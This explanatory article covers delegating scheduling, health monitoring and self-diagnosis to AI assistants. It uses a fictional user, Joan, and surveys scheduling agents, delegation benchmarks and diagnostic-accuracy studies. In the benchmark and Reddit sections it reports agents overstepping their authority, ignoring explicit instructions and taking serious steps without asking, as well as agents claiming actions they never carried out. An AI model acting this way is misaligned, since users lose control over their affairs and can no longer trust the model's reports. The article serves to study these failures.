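# Delegating personal decisions to AI assistants: scheduling, health monitoring and self-diagnosis

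## What people hand over: advice, monitoring and action

An AI assistant is a program that takes over part of a personal task, such as finding a meeting time, tracking a pulse or answering a question about a rash. Most current assistants run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on huge amounts of text that answers in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. Thirty-two percent of American adults had used such programs for health within the past year, according to a March 2026 poll that Tanatarova (2026) cites in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*.

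Delegation means letting an assistant advise on, monitor or carry out a personal decision or task that the person would otherwise handle alone. When advising, the assistant answers a question and the person decides what to do. When monitoring, it checks a stream of data, such as heart rate, and raises an alert when a reading crosses a threshold. When acting, it carries out tasks in the person's name, such as sending an email, moving an appointment or paying a bill. Assistants that can do this are called agents. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, defines them in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* as "AI assistants that can take action on your behalf".

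People hand over more as they move from advice to monitoring to action. Someone who asks an AI assistant for advice still makes the decision. Someone who relies on it for monitoring stops checking for themselves and leaves it to judge whether there is anything to decide. Letting the assistant act can mean handing over the decision too. The danger often doesn't increase in the same order.

### One person, three forms

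Joan is a fictional 58-year-old who manages a garden centre and wears a smartwatch. She has connected her ChatGPT account to her email, calendar and medical records.

On Monday Joan's agent finds that a supplier meeting on Tuesday overlaps with her cardiology appointment. It moves the meeting to Thursday and sends the other three attendees a new invitation. Suppose the supplier spends Thursdays at a market two hours away. He sees the problem when the invitation arrives and writes back. If he overlooks it, Joan may spot the change when she next opens her calendar, and if she misses it too, the mistake becomes clear on Thursday when he doesn't turn up. The error lasts a few days at most, and several people can catch it. Undoing it takes another invitation and perhaps an apology, though anyone who has already changed a train ticket may not get the money back.

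That depends on which appointment the agent moved. If it had given up the cardiology slot that Joan had waited four months for, the clinic could have passed it to another patient within the hour. The software can restore the entry in her calendar, but that would not get the slot back.

Joan can also limit the agent to giving advice. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* recommends a standing instruction that the agent may draft emails but never send them, and that approving one message does not approve the next. Under that rule, the agent would only draft the message moving the meeting, and Joan would decide whether to send it. What she hands over therefore depends at least as much on the permissions she sets as on the product she uses.

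A user can cancel a meeting more easily than she can remove what an AI agent has retained about her. With OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, she can stop an agent's tasks but cannot delete individual memories. She has to delete the whole agent to clear what it has retained, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

Joan's watch buzzes because she has set it to alert her when her pulse stays above 120 beats a minute for ten minutes while she sits still. If the alert is wrong, perhaps because the strap was loose, she quickly finds out herself by counting her pulse at the wrist and getting 76. The false alarm frightens her and might also have led to an unnecessary doctor's visit, but neither would do her lasting harm.

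The opposite error is to miss a real problem. Suppose Joan's heart occasionally slips into an irregular rhythm that raises her risk of a stroke, but beats at only 95 a minute. Her watch's limit is 120, so it gives no alert, just as when she is well. Nobody notices the rhythm, because she has left the monitoring to the watch. A doctor may find it months later at a routine check, or after a stroke. Treatment can start then, but she will have gone without its protection for those months.

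Then, on Friday night, after a day of lifting bags of compost, Joan feels a pressure in her chest and asks the chatbot about it. It answers that she has probably strained a muscle and should see a doctor next week if the pressure persists. Formally, she has handed over nothing, and she can still ignore the answer, ring a neighbour or call an ambulance. But it is eleven at night, and nobody else sees the exchange or can write back to correct it. If the cause is a blocked artery, she may not find out that the answer was wrong until she gets worse, and heart muscle that dies from lack of blood does not grow back. If the answer had wrongly sent her to hospital, doctors would probably have found the mistake the same night. She would have lost some sleep and, in the United States, quite possibly received a bill.

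In this example, the form of delegation that leaves Joan the most control gives her the least protection against a mistake. Other people can catch a calendar error and she can easily undo it, but on Friday night she has only her own doubt to rely on. The example somewhat exaggerates the contrast, since an agent that pays the wrong person can do lasting damage and many questions people put to chatbots are far less serious than chest pain. Still, judging a delegation requires knowing who would catch an error, how soon, and whether anything could then be done about it, none of which is settled by how much control the person formally keeps.

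### How tests count the mistakes

Joan's question on Friday night is about triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care, and where. Under-triage is advice that is less urgent than the case requires, such as telling a woman with a heart attack to wait a week. Over-triage is the opposite error, such as sending someone with a strained muscle to the emergency department.

Researchers can't reasonably wait for bad advice to harm real patients, so they often test AI health tools with vignettes. These are short written patient cases, with the age, symptoms and some history, for which doctors have settled the right answer in advance. In early 2026, a team at Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system, tested ChatGPT's health service in roughly this way, comparing its advice on the urgency of clinical scenarios with physicians' decisions. The method makes it easy to compare tools,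 but a vignette gives the information completely and in order, whereas a real user may type whatever comes to mind.

Suppose a researcher tries a chatbot on 200 vignettes about chest pain, 40 of which describe emergencies. The counts below are invented.

| | Advice: go to hospital now | Advice: wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| No emergency | 32 | 128 | 160 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. Here the condition is having an emergency, and the chatbot flags 36 of 40 emergencies, so its sensitivity is 90 percent. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag, which here is 128 of 160, or 80 percent. The 4 missed emergencies in the top row are under-triaged, and the 32 flagged non-emergencies in the bottom row are over-triaged. Real triage usually has more than two levels, so a tool can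 also under-triage by advising an appointment this week for someone who should be seen tonight.

Overall accuracy barely distinguishes the chatbot from a program that prints "wait" every time and so misses every emergency. In the table, the chatbot is right in 164 of 200 cases, or 82 percent, while that program would be right in 160, or 80 percent. Their sensitivity differs far more, at 90 percent for the chatbot and zero for the program.

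Sensitivity alone is also a poor guide, because a program that always printed "go to hospital now" would have a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of zero. Most tools have some setting that trades one against the other, and on Joan's watch it is the alert limit. If she lowers the limit from 120 to 100, the watch will catch more of the episodes that matter, but it will also buzz more often when nothing is wrong. The right limit depends as much on how bad a missed episode or a false alarm would be for Joan as it does on the sensor.

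### From separate tools to one account

For most of their history, advice, monitoring and action came in separate tools. For action, researchers in the early 1990s built calendar agents that learned a user's scheduling habits from her past choices. Advice reached a wide public later that decade through web search. A search engine returned pages about chest pain, and the reader had to work out which applied to her. Symptom checkers, which spread in the 2000s, instead asked a fixed series of questions and returned possible conditions or a recommendation on where to seek care. Monitoring moved to the wrist in the 2010s, and Apple added watch alerts for a high heart rate in 2017 and an irregular rhythm in 2018.

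ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Unlike a symptom checker, it accepted any question in any wording and allowed follow-up questions, but it could only give answers. In July 2025 OpenAI added a mode that could carry out tasks on websites using its own computer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) includes a sample request for a briefing on upcoming client meetings drawn from the user's calendar. MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026) describes a later integration with Apple's iCloud that lets ChatGPT read, schedule and update events in a phone's calendar.

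OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 for a small group of early users, with a waitlist for others. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) presents it as a separate space within ChatGPT where people could connect medical records and wellness apps, and where health information stayed apart from other chats. But more than 70 percent of the health conversations among people with access took place outside that space, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). So when the company opened the service to American adults on 23 July, it let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation. Android support followed in November. Users can now ask whether their most active days coincide with their longer nights of sleep, in an example from TechRadar's *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*.

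ChatGPT also does some monitoring. It may send an update unprompted when new medical records arrive or when it detects a new trend in the user's Apple Health data, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The trend trigger is less clearly defined than the alert on Joan's watch, because she chose the watch's limit of 120 herself but has no such number for what counts as a "trend".

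ChatGPT has been able to act on request since July 2025. A dot, an agent that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations. Its owner can write rules for which actions it may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). When it has no assigned task, it does background research through read-only connections, so it cannot send messages. In early December OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus subscription worldwide and to its paying users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, but the health service remained available only in the United States. With both switched on, a dot might, for example, suggest a better time for a training run when the user's schedule changes, according to OpenAI's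 *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

Other companies sell similar general agents, including Anthropic's Claude Cowork. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* names Microsoft's Autopilot and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, and reports an estimate of about 2.8 million downloads for Meta's Muse in its first two weeks.

By the end of 2026, Joan can get advice, monitoring and action from one account. This is convenient, but it lets an error in one affect the next. OpenAI warns that a connected record may still list a medication after the patient has stopped taking it. Suppose Joan stopped taking a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, in April, but her record still lists it. Her resting pulse rises over the spring. An assistant working from that record would miss the most obvious explanation, that she stopped the drug, so its summary of the trend may be wrong, and so may any changes her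 agent then makes to her training plan.

She can correct the entry, but only in her ChatGPT profile. The service cannot edit the clinic's record or write to Apple Health, which keeps the assistant's mistakes out of her medical file but also leaves the clinic's mistake uncorrected.

OpenAI describes the health service as a support for medical care and does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment. Joan can still type her question on Friday night. The company says it has trained its models to recognise when someone may need urgent care, which suggests that it expects such questions.

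The terms for handing over data also changed within the year. In July OpenAI promised not to train its models on connected health data or on conversations that used it, whatever the user's settings. By late November the promise still covered the synced data, but Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora analiza la actividad física y salud en Android* (2026) reported that OpenAI could now train on conversations that mentioned the data unless the user switched off a general setting.

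Permissions shifted in a similar direction. At the July launch, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected records to personalise an answer. Since September, a new connection follows the user's general plugin setting, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions". OpenAI's menu places this option one step above "Allow read actions", so it presumably includes reading. If so, someone who connected their records in October is asked only if they change the setting, whereas someone who connected them in July was asked each time unless they turned this off.

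## Scheduling: learning preferences and knowing when to ask

Joan's agent moved her supplier meeting to Thursday without asking her. To do that well, it had to predict which of the two clashing appointments she would rather move, then decide whether the prediction was good enough to act on. In the early 1990s, Robyn Kozierok and Pattie Maes, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a scheduling agent that kept these two steps separate, which makes it easy to see how each one works.

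### An agent that learned by watching

The MIT agent ran beside an ordinary electronic calendar and began with very little knowledge of its user. *Learning Interface Agents* explains why Maes and Kozierok didn't rely on users to write its rules. A user would have to notice each chance to use a rule, express it in a formal language and update it as her habits changed. Programmers could write in the knowledge instead, but that takes a huge amount of work and leaves the agent unable to adapt. So Maes and Kozierok had the agent copy its user. This works only if the user's behaviour is repetitive, and it is worth the trouble only if people's habits differ, since otherwise one set of rules could serve everybody.

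*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes an agent that stored each of the user's responses to invitations (accept, decline, ask for another time) with a description of the situation. The description had 32 features, covering the meeting itself, any conflicting meetings, and how full the user's day and week were.

When a new invitation arrived, the agent measured how far it was from every stored case, weighting each feature according to the user's own record. If she had nearly always accepted meetings called by her director, for example, the agent would give the caller's name a heavy weight when the director called another one. The agent then predicted the action with the most support among the five closest cases, giving closer cases more weight.

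It also calculated a confidence level for each prediction:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂)/5

Here d₁ is the distance to the closest case in which the user took the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of the five cases in which she took it. Similarly, d₂ and n₂ are the distance and count for cases in which she did something else. Cases beyond a fixed distance don't count towards n₁ or n₂, and the agent treats a negative result as zero.

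Suppose the five closest cases are four acceptances and one refusal, all near enough to count. The closest acceptance is at distance 2 and the refusal at distance 4. Then (2/4) ÷ (4/1) is 0.125, and subtracting this from 1 gives a confidence in "accept" of 0.875. Now suppose only two of the five cases are near enough, an acceptance at distance 6 and a refusal at distance 9. The same calculation gives 0.33, which is multiplied by 2/5 because only two of the five cases count, so the confidence is only 0.13. This multiplication keeps a new agent's confidence low when it has seen few similar cases.

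Users set two thresholds on this scale. Above the lower "tell-me" threshold, the agent offered its prediction as a suggestion. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and listed the action in a report users could read later. Users could set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, and Maes and Kozierok suggest a higher do-it threshold for actions that are harder to reverse.

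The confidence formula measures only how closely the past cases agree, so a confidence of 0.875 doesn't mean that the agent is right 87.5 percent of the time. To choose a sensible threshold, the user needs to know how often predictions at that level of confidence have been right. Kozierok and Maes planned to show her this in a graph that marks each of the agent's past predictions as right or wrong.

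When a prediction was wrong, the agent showed the past cases it had relied on, and the user could tell it that it had given a person or topic too much or too little importance. The agent then adjusted its ratings. It also used its ratings of people to schedule group meetings. The organiser's agent collected the free slots from everyone's agents and asked each agent to score the slots and rate the other participants. It then added up the scores for each slot, weighting each person's score by the importance the others gave her. A professor whose students all rate her highly therefore has more influence over the meeting time than any of the students, which is one way a calendar assistant can end up setting its users' priorities as well as following them.

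Kozierok and Maes tested seven such agents on several months of invented meetings for a research group. Each agent's first five predictions were essentially random. After that, the agents made far fewer wrong predictions and their confidence in those stayed low, while their confidence in correct predictions began to rise. The researchers twice had the agents propose a time for the whole group, and everyone could accept both proposals. The second was less convenient for two people, but a manual check found no slot that would have suited everyone better.

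These results show that the method can learn a consistent pattern of behaviour when there is one. They are much weaker evidence about real people, because the researchers gave each imaginary user a set of preferences and then chose her answers to fit them. Maes and Kozierok expected real users' inconsistencies to slow the learning.

### Two later systems: CAP and PTIME

Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested the idea on real calendars in the same years. Their Calendar Apprentice, or CAP, predicted details of a meeting such as its location, length and day of the week. It offered each prediction as a default that the user could accept or overwrite, so every entry also tested the program. Kozierok and Maes note that in the group's early results, learning programs of this kind often outperformed hand-coded ones.

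In 1994 Mitchell and colleagues reported that CAP had learned several thousand rules about its users' preferences over about five user-years. Its accuracy fell when a new semester changed people's routines, and recovered once the program had enough data on the new ones. Any assistant that learns from habit has this weakness, which is awkward because a person who has just changed jobs or had a child probably has more rearranging to do than usual and an assistant with less information about how she wants it done.

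PTIME, which researchers at SRI International in California developed in the 2000s, depended less on past meetings. A user could ask for an hour with two colleagues next week, preferably in the morning. PTIME treated the request as a set of constraints, some required and some flexible, and searched for the times that best satisfied them. It then presented several options and learned from the user's choice how much she cared about, say, keeping mornings free compared with avoiding back-to-back meetings. It could also negotiate with the other participants when no time suited everyone. Constraints let a program schedule a meeting unlike any the user has held before, but she has to state what she wants and spend time comparing options.

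The MIT agent left its users to decide how sure an assistant should be before it stops asking, and neither of the other two systems removed the need for that decision.

### When acting is better than asking

An agent can decide whether to ask with a simple calculation. Suppose Joan's agent wants to move the supplier meeting to Thursday, and the move is right with probability p. Let b be the value of a right move to Joan, c the harm of a wrong one, and k the burden of answering a question, all measured in minutes of her time.

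If the agent acts at once, the expected value is pb − (1 − p)c. If it asks first, Joan corrects any mistake, so she gets the right move and pays for one question, which comes to b − k. Acting is better when

pb − (1 − p)c > b − k

and this rearranges to

p > 1 − k/(b + c).

The sum b + c appears because a wrong move means Joan has to repair the damage and also misses the benefit of the right move. The agent should act without asking only if the chance of an error, multiplied by that sum, is smaller than the burden of being asked.

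Suppose a right move saves Joan 5 minutes, a wrong one loses her 15 minutes to messages and apologies, and a question takes her 1 minute. A wrong move then leaves her 20 minutes worse off than a right one, so the agent needs to be 95 percent sure before acting without asking. At 90 percent, acting would lose her an average of 2 minutes to errors, so the agent should ask. At 97 percent the average loss falls to 0.6 minutes, which is less than the question would take.

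The cardiology appointment is different because losing it by mistake could mean another four-month wait. Even if we put the damage at only 600 minutes, the agent has to be about 99.8 percent sure before it moves the appointment without asking.

Showing that an agent is that reliable would be very hard. Joan would need to see about 60 comparable moves in a row without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that it errs in fewer than one case in 20. She would need about 1,800 to be equally confident that it errs in fewer than one case in 605, as the higher threshold requires. That would take about seven years at five moves a week. For appointments like this one, a rule that the agent must always ask is much easier to justify than any confidence score.

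The example also shows a gap in the MIT design, which set thresholds by kind of action. Moving the supplier and moving the cardiologist are both rescheduling, so they would share a do-it threshold, and one low enough to be useful for the supplier would be far too low for the cardiologist. The MIT agent avoided this problem because it couldn't make personal appointments for the user. Joan's agent can, so she needs rules that depend on the appointment.

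The time a question takes also varies. If Joan is serving a customer and an interruption takes 4 minutes, the threshold for the supplier meeting drops to 80 percent. The rule also depends on her reading the question and answering it correctly. If she approves everything without looking, the agent's questions take up her time without preventing any mistakes.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research built this kind of reasoning into a working program, LookOut, which he described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). LookOut read the email a user had open and could turn it into a calendar entry. It used the wording of the message to estimate the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then compared the expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is) of creating the entry, asking her, or leaving her alone.

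Because the program can now also leave Joan alone, there are two thresholds. A question is worth pb − k, since she gets the benefit only if she did want a meeting. With the figures for the supplier meeting, the program should stay silent when p is below k/b, or 20 percent, and act without asking when p is above 1 − k/c, or about 93 percent. In between, it should ask. The MIT agent has the same three zones, but its users had to choose the boundaries by judgement, whereas here they are calculated from b, c and k.

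Horvitz also studied how long people spend reading messages of different lengths, so that LookOut could delay its offer until the user had probably finished reading.

### What current agents do when a detail is missing

An agent built on an LLM can handle far more varied requests than any of these systems, but its developers usually use written instructions, not a formula, to tell it when to ask. In the *iPrefBench* experiments, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Ohio State University and Apple instructed the agent to work out open details from what it knew about the user. If a detail really mattered and the agent couldn't settle it confidently, it was to ask instead of guessing.

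One study tested seven agents on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps, filled with an invented person's data. Each agent received a log of 3,051 of this person's actions and could ask questions of a second AI system that played the user. The 130 tasks left out details on purpose. For example, a request to book "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow doesn't name the restaurant, the time or the number of guests. The log shows which restaurant is the usual one, so asking about it would waste the user's time. The time and the number of guests depend on the occasion, so the agent can only learn them by asking.

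The agents were much better at operating the phone than at getting the details right. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 91.6 percent on carrying out the required operations but got everything right in only 47.7 percent of tasks. The tasks contained on average 0.89 details that only the user could supply, yet the agents asked between 0.08 and 0.35 questions per task. Even Claude Opus 5 asked for only about 44 percent of the details it needed. The agents usually phrased their questions well, so their main problem was recognising when to ask.

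Ning and colleagues then manually reviewed every failed run of two agents and distinguished two ways of getting an ask-only detail wrong. In a "silent default", the agent doesn't notice that a decision is needed. For example, one agent had to book a round trip without being told the dates, and it kept the dates the app had filled in. In a "silent guess", the agent notices the decision but picks a value without asking. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, often considered asking in its reasoning but then justified a guess instead.

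The two errors need different remedies. The act-or-ask rule can prevent a silent guess but not a silent default, because an agent that doesn't realise it is making a choice has no probability to compare with a threshold. Joan might also find a silent default harder to spot, because a meeting booked for the calendar's standard 30 minutes looks normal until the supplier arrives with samples that take an hour to go through.

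The agent can make two similar errors with details that the log does reveal, by overlooking a preference or inferring the wrong one. At least one of the four errors appeared in 89 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's failed runs and 84 percent of Qwen3.8-27B's. Most failures therefore involved a wrong choice on the user's behalf, and relatively few came only from trouble navigating an app.

Giving the agents more of the log helped them infer preferences and ask fewer needless questions, but it didn't make them better at asking the necessary ones. Qwen3.8-27B asked for 33.6 percent of the ask-only details when it had little or no history, but only 21.2 percent when it had the full log. An agent with more of Joan's history may be more likely to guess what she wants this time instead of asking.

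Adding a separate step before the task helped more. Two agents first listed what they couldn't determine from the log, then asked the user about it before operating the phone.

| Agent | Questions first? | Tasks completely right | Ask-only details requested | Requests that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% |
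| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% |

Both agents completed more tasks correctly but also asked more unnecessary questions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much time the questions take and how much time the avoided errors save. Claude Sonnet 5 asked about 1.1 more questions per task and got 14.6 percent more of the tasks right. With the figures for Joan's supplier meeting, the extra questions would take her 1.1 minutes per task and the avoided errors would save her about 2.9, so the questions would be worth asking.

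The saving would probably be smaller in everyday use. When an agent could learn an answer only by asking, the researchers made that answer differ from the app's default wherever possible, so that the agent couldn't succeed by luck. This is a fair test of whether agents ask, but real defaults exist because they are often what people want. All the tasks also concern one invented person, whose history the researchers adjusted where it didn't show a clear preference. Real people's records are messier, and an agent working from them would presumably have more to ask about.

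### Judging an action and carrying it out

An agent may have all the facts it needs to make a change and still lack permission to make it. Suppose Joan writes, "Check tomorrow for clashes and tell me what you find." The agent finds a clash and knows which meeting she would move, but she has only asked it to report what it finds.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios involving calendars, messages, files and purchases. Each scenario gave an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Many scenarios came in pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the user had requested the action or whether it was reversible. Three computer science students labelled the right response for each scenario.

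The models responded most strongly to whether the user had asked for the action. In one pair, the same calendar change followed an instruction either to move a meeting or only to review the calendar for conflicts. When the instruction no longer covered the action, the models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often. The students' votes for acting fell only from 81 to 53 percent, so many of them would still have let the assistant fix the clash.

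The act-or-ask rule implies that an agent should ask more often when an error would do more harm. The models followed it unevenly. Making an action irreversible reduced how often they acted by 17 to 63 points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes reduced it by up to 65 points in one model but not in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, even though that model agreed with the students more often than any other. These figures are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

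Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. That could be a fault, since Joan may not want a clumsy message to reach her supplier. But other people can also catch mistakes, so a calendar change that nobody else sees may well be the one the assistant most needs to ask about.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, without showing them a proposed action. Every model asked the user less often than it had when it was only judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5 percent of its judgements, but it asked the user a question in only 4.2 percent of the tasks, although every task offered a way to ask.

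A model that gives careful answers about permission may therefore be much less careful when it has Joan's calendar open. The experiment can't show why, because when the models had to act, they also had to construct the action themselves, answer in a different format and work without any mention of permission. Any of these differences might explain the drop. Whatever the cause, asking a chatbot whether it would check with her before moving an appointment tells Joan little about whether it will.

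The wording of the question also mattered. Pochampally gave the models the same scenarios in five equivalent formats, such as with the options reordered or not listed. The share of cases in which a model chose to act shifted by as much as 52.5 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B, the most sensitive model, and by 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8, the least sensitive. A single score for a model's caution may therefore partly reflect how the tester phrased the question.

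The scenarios are short and synthetic, and the standard comes from only three students, who all agreed on just 79 of the 156. But evidence more closely tied to real incidents supports the same conclusion. Pochampally describes another benchmark, AuthorizationBench, whose 286 tasks derive from 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their authority. Agents in that test went beyond what the user had authorised in 10.5 to 26.6 percent of runs, and those that asked first exceeded their authority less often. Messages from outsiders can also misdirect an assistant that reads them.

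Asking helps only if the answer tells the agent what to do. Pochampally replied to the agents' questions with a plain yes and let them continue. After a simple request for permission, they went ahead with the action in 97.5 percent of cases. After a question about timing, they did so in only 33.3 percent. A "yes" doesn't answer a question like "today or tomorrow?" An agent that wants to move Joan's meeting should name the meeting and the new time, so that she can approve the change with one word.

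For someone setting up an agent, the most useful result is that models follow explicit rules well. Pochampally gave three of the models written policies that determined when to act and when to ask. With policies in ordinary language, their accuracy was between 97.3 and 100 percent, and their few errors were all unnecessary questions. Problems arise mainly when the user leaves the model to decide when to ask. Besides the rule against sending emails, Joan could therefore give her agent a standing instruction never to move a medical appointment without her approval.

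### What users complain about

Rules may work less well in long, complicated jobs than in short tests. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used an LLM to find cases in which users reported that an agent had carried out a task in a way they didn't expect or want. It found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts.

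The researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories. Several of them are easy to imagine in a calendar:

| Failure | What it might look like in Joan's calendar | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | The agent moves a medical appointment despite her rule | 13.0% |
| Reporting an action that never happened | It tells her that it sent the new invitation, but it didn't | 10.3% |
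| Going beyond the task | She asks for one change and it reorganises her week | 7.5% |
| Taking a serious step without asking | It cancels the cardiology slot | 4.2% |
| Asking when it should have acted | It wants approval for every reminder | 1.2% |

The calendar examples are invented, and most of the posts came from forums where people discuss programming. The percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often an agent fails or reliably show which failures are most common. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures they had met most often were not the ones reported most often on the forums.

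Still, the top row is a reason not to rely on instructions alone. Pochampally's models followed written rules almost perfectly in brief, well-defined cases, while Reddit users describe agents that ignored clear instructions. Both can be true, because a rule may be easier to follow in a single decision than over an hour of work with many steps. The models have also changed. Complaints about agents departing from instructions or agreed plans fell from 31 percent of the failures at the start of the period to 21 percent at the end.

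A permission setting is safer than an instruction, where the software allows it. If Joan's email connection only lets the agent create drafts, the agent can't use it to send a message even if it misreads or forgets her rule. The users in the survey tended to propose such restrictions for agents that overstepped their authority, but their most common remedy for failures in general was to change the instructions.

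They also rated how serious each failure would be and how easily they would notice it. On the whole, they expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, including serious steps taken without permission. They rated needless questions among the mildest failures, which fits the act-or-ask rule's assumption that a question usually does much less harm than a mistake. However, nearly half of these users were software engineers, and other people may have less patience with questions.

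A failure that is hard to notice also does more harm, because other people may have changed their plans by the time Joan corrects it. The cost c in the rule depends partly on when she finds out, so an agent that reports its actions promptly and accurately can reasonably have more freedom.

However, the agent's report is a weak safeguard because agents sometimes say they've done things they haven't. One user in the survey had started checking the changes to his files before accepting them, instead of relying on the agent's summary. Joan can likewise check the calendar herself and, for important appointments such as Tuesday's at the clinic, confirm the booking with the clinic.

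## Naming the illness: how accurate self-diagnosis is

Joan can confirm her appointment by ringing the clinic, but she can't confirm a chatbot's explanation of the pressure in her chest that way, because finding the cause takes an examination, a heart tracing and a blood test. She can only judge how far to trust the answer by how often such tools have been right before. Researchers have measured this for more than a decade, and their accuracy figures range from 3 percent to almost 90 percent. Much of that variation comes from which cases they chose and what they counted as right.

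### What counts as a correct diagnosis

A doctor who sees a patient with chest pressure draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, usually ranked by likelihood. Suppose Joan is having a heart attack on Friday night and asks the chatbot for such a list. It gives her a strained muscle, acid reflux, inflamed rib cartilage, a heart attack and a panic attack, in that order. The score her list gets depends on the scoring rule.

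| The answer counts as right if | Joan's list |
|---|---|
| the true condition comes first | Wrong |
| the true condition is in the top three | Wrong |
| the true condition is in the top five | Right |
| the answer doesn't rule the true condition out | Right |
| the list has every condition a doctor should consider, and no others | Wrong, because a blood clot in the lung is missing |

Researchers often measure accuracy in several ways at once. Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, counted how often symptom checkers listed the right condition first, how often in the top five, and how often at all.

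Counting only the top condition can give dangerous advice a high score, just as overall accuracy did for the program that always printed "wait". If 60 of 100 people with symptoms like Joan's have strained a muscle and 8 are having a heart attack, a chatbot that always answers "strained muscle" is right 60 times but misses all 8 heart attacks. A chatbot that also lists a heart attack in fourth place might save some of those 8 people, but its score would be no higher.

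Looser rules let a tool pass by listing nearly everything. The reply "many things can cause chest pressure" is useless to Joan because it rules nothing out.

### Symptom checkers and web searches

In 2015 Semigran and colleagues published an audit of 23 free symptom checkers, using 45 patient vignettes. A third of the cases were emergencies, such as a clot in the lung, a third needed a doctor less urgently, and a third needed only self-care. The tools listed the right condition first 34 percent of the time and among their top 20 suggestions 58 percent of the time, according to I.M. Matters (2015), a publication of the American College of Physicians.

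The same group later compared the symptom checkers with physicians on 43 vignettes. The review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* reports that physicians named the right condition first in 72.1 percent of cases and included it in their top three in 84.3 percent. The symptom checkers included it in their top three in 51.2 percent.

The tools listed the right condition first in 34 percent of cases, among the top three in about 51 percent, and among the top twenty in 58 percent. The figures come from slightly different sets of cases, but they show clearly enough that when the right condition wasn't near the top, it was usually missing altogether. A patient would therefore have gained little by reading all twenty.

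Accuracy varied widely between symptom checkers. In Semigran's audit, the weakest tool put the right condition first in 5 percent of cases and the strongest in 50 percent, according to *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022). That review covers ten studies and 48 symptom checkers. In the studies that reported an overall average, the right condition came first in 19 to 37.9 percent of cases.

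The choice of patients mattered at least as much. WebMD's symptom checker, which appeared in eight of the ten studies, scored 53 percent on vignettes written for Australia and 3 percent on the records of emergency patients with hepatitis C. Wallace and colleagues point out that doctors usually need blood tests or scans to identify illnesses such as HIV and cancer. Even the best symptom questionnaire can't be expected to name these reliably. Six of the ten studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, so the averages are rough.

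People can also search for their symptoms online and judge the results themselves. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, measured how much this helps. They gave each of 5,000 American adults one of 48 cases, all under 50 words, and asked them to imagine it was happening to a close relative. Participants named the three most likely conditions, searched the web however they liked for an average of 12 minutes, and then answered again.

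Before searching, 49.8 percent had the right condition among their three, and afterwards 54.0 percent did. The gain was small partly because searching also misled some people. About 19 percent of those who had been wrong found the right condition, but about 11 percent of those who had been right dropped it. Average confidence was the same before and after. There was no control group that spent the 12 minutes rethinking the case without searching, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about it again.

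The 54 percent for web searches is not directly comparable with the 51 percent for symptom checkers, because the web search cases were probably easier. Levine and Mehrotra left out highly obscure presentations, and the 21 primary care doctors who checked their vignettes without using the internet named the right condition in 95.7 percent, a far higher share than physicians achieved in the comparison with symptom checkers.

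### Language models on written cases

An LLM's measured accuracy also depends on whether the right condition must be its top choice or only appear on its list. *Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions*, an early study, tested ChatGPT-3.5 on 40 published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. The model's list of possible conditions included the right one in 17 cases (42.5 percent). When asked to narrow the list to the most likely condition, it chose the right one in 11 cases (27.5 percent).

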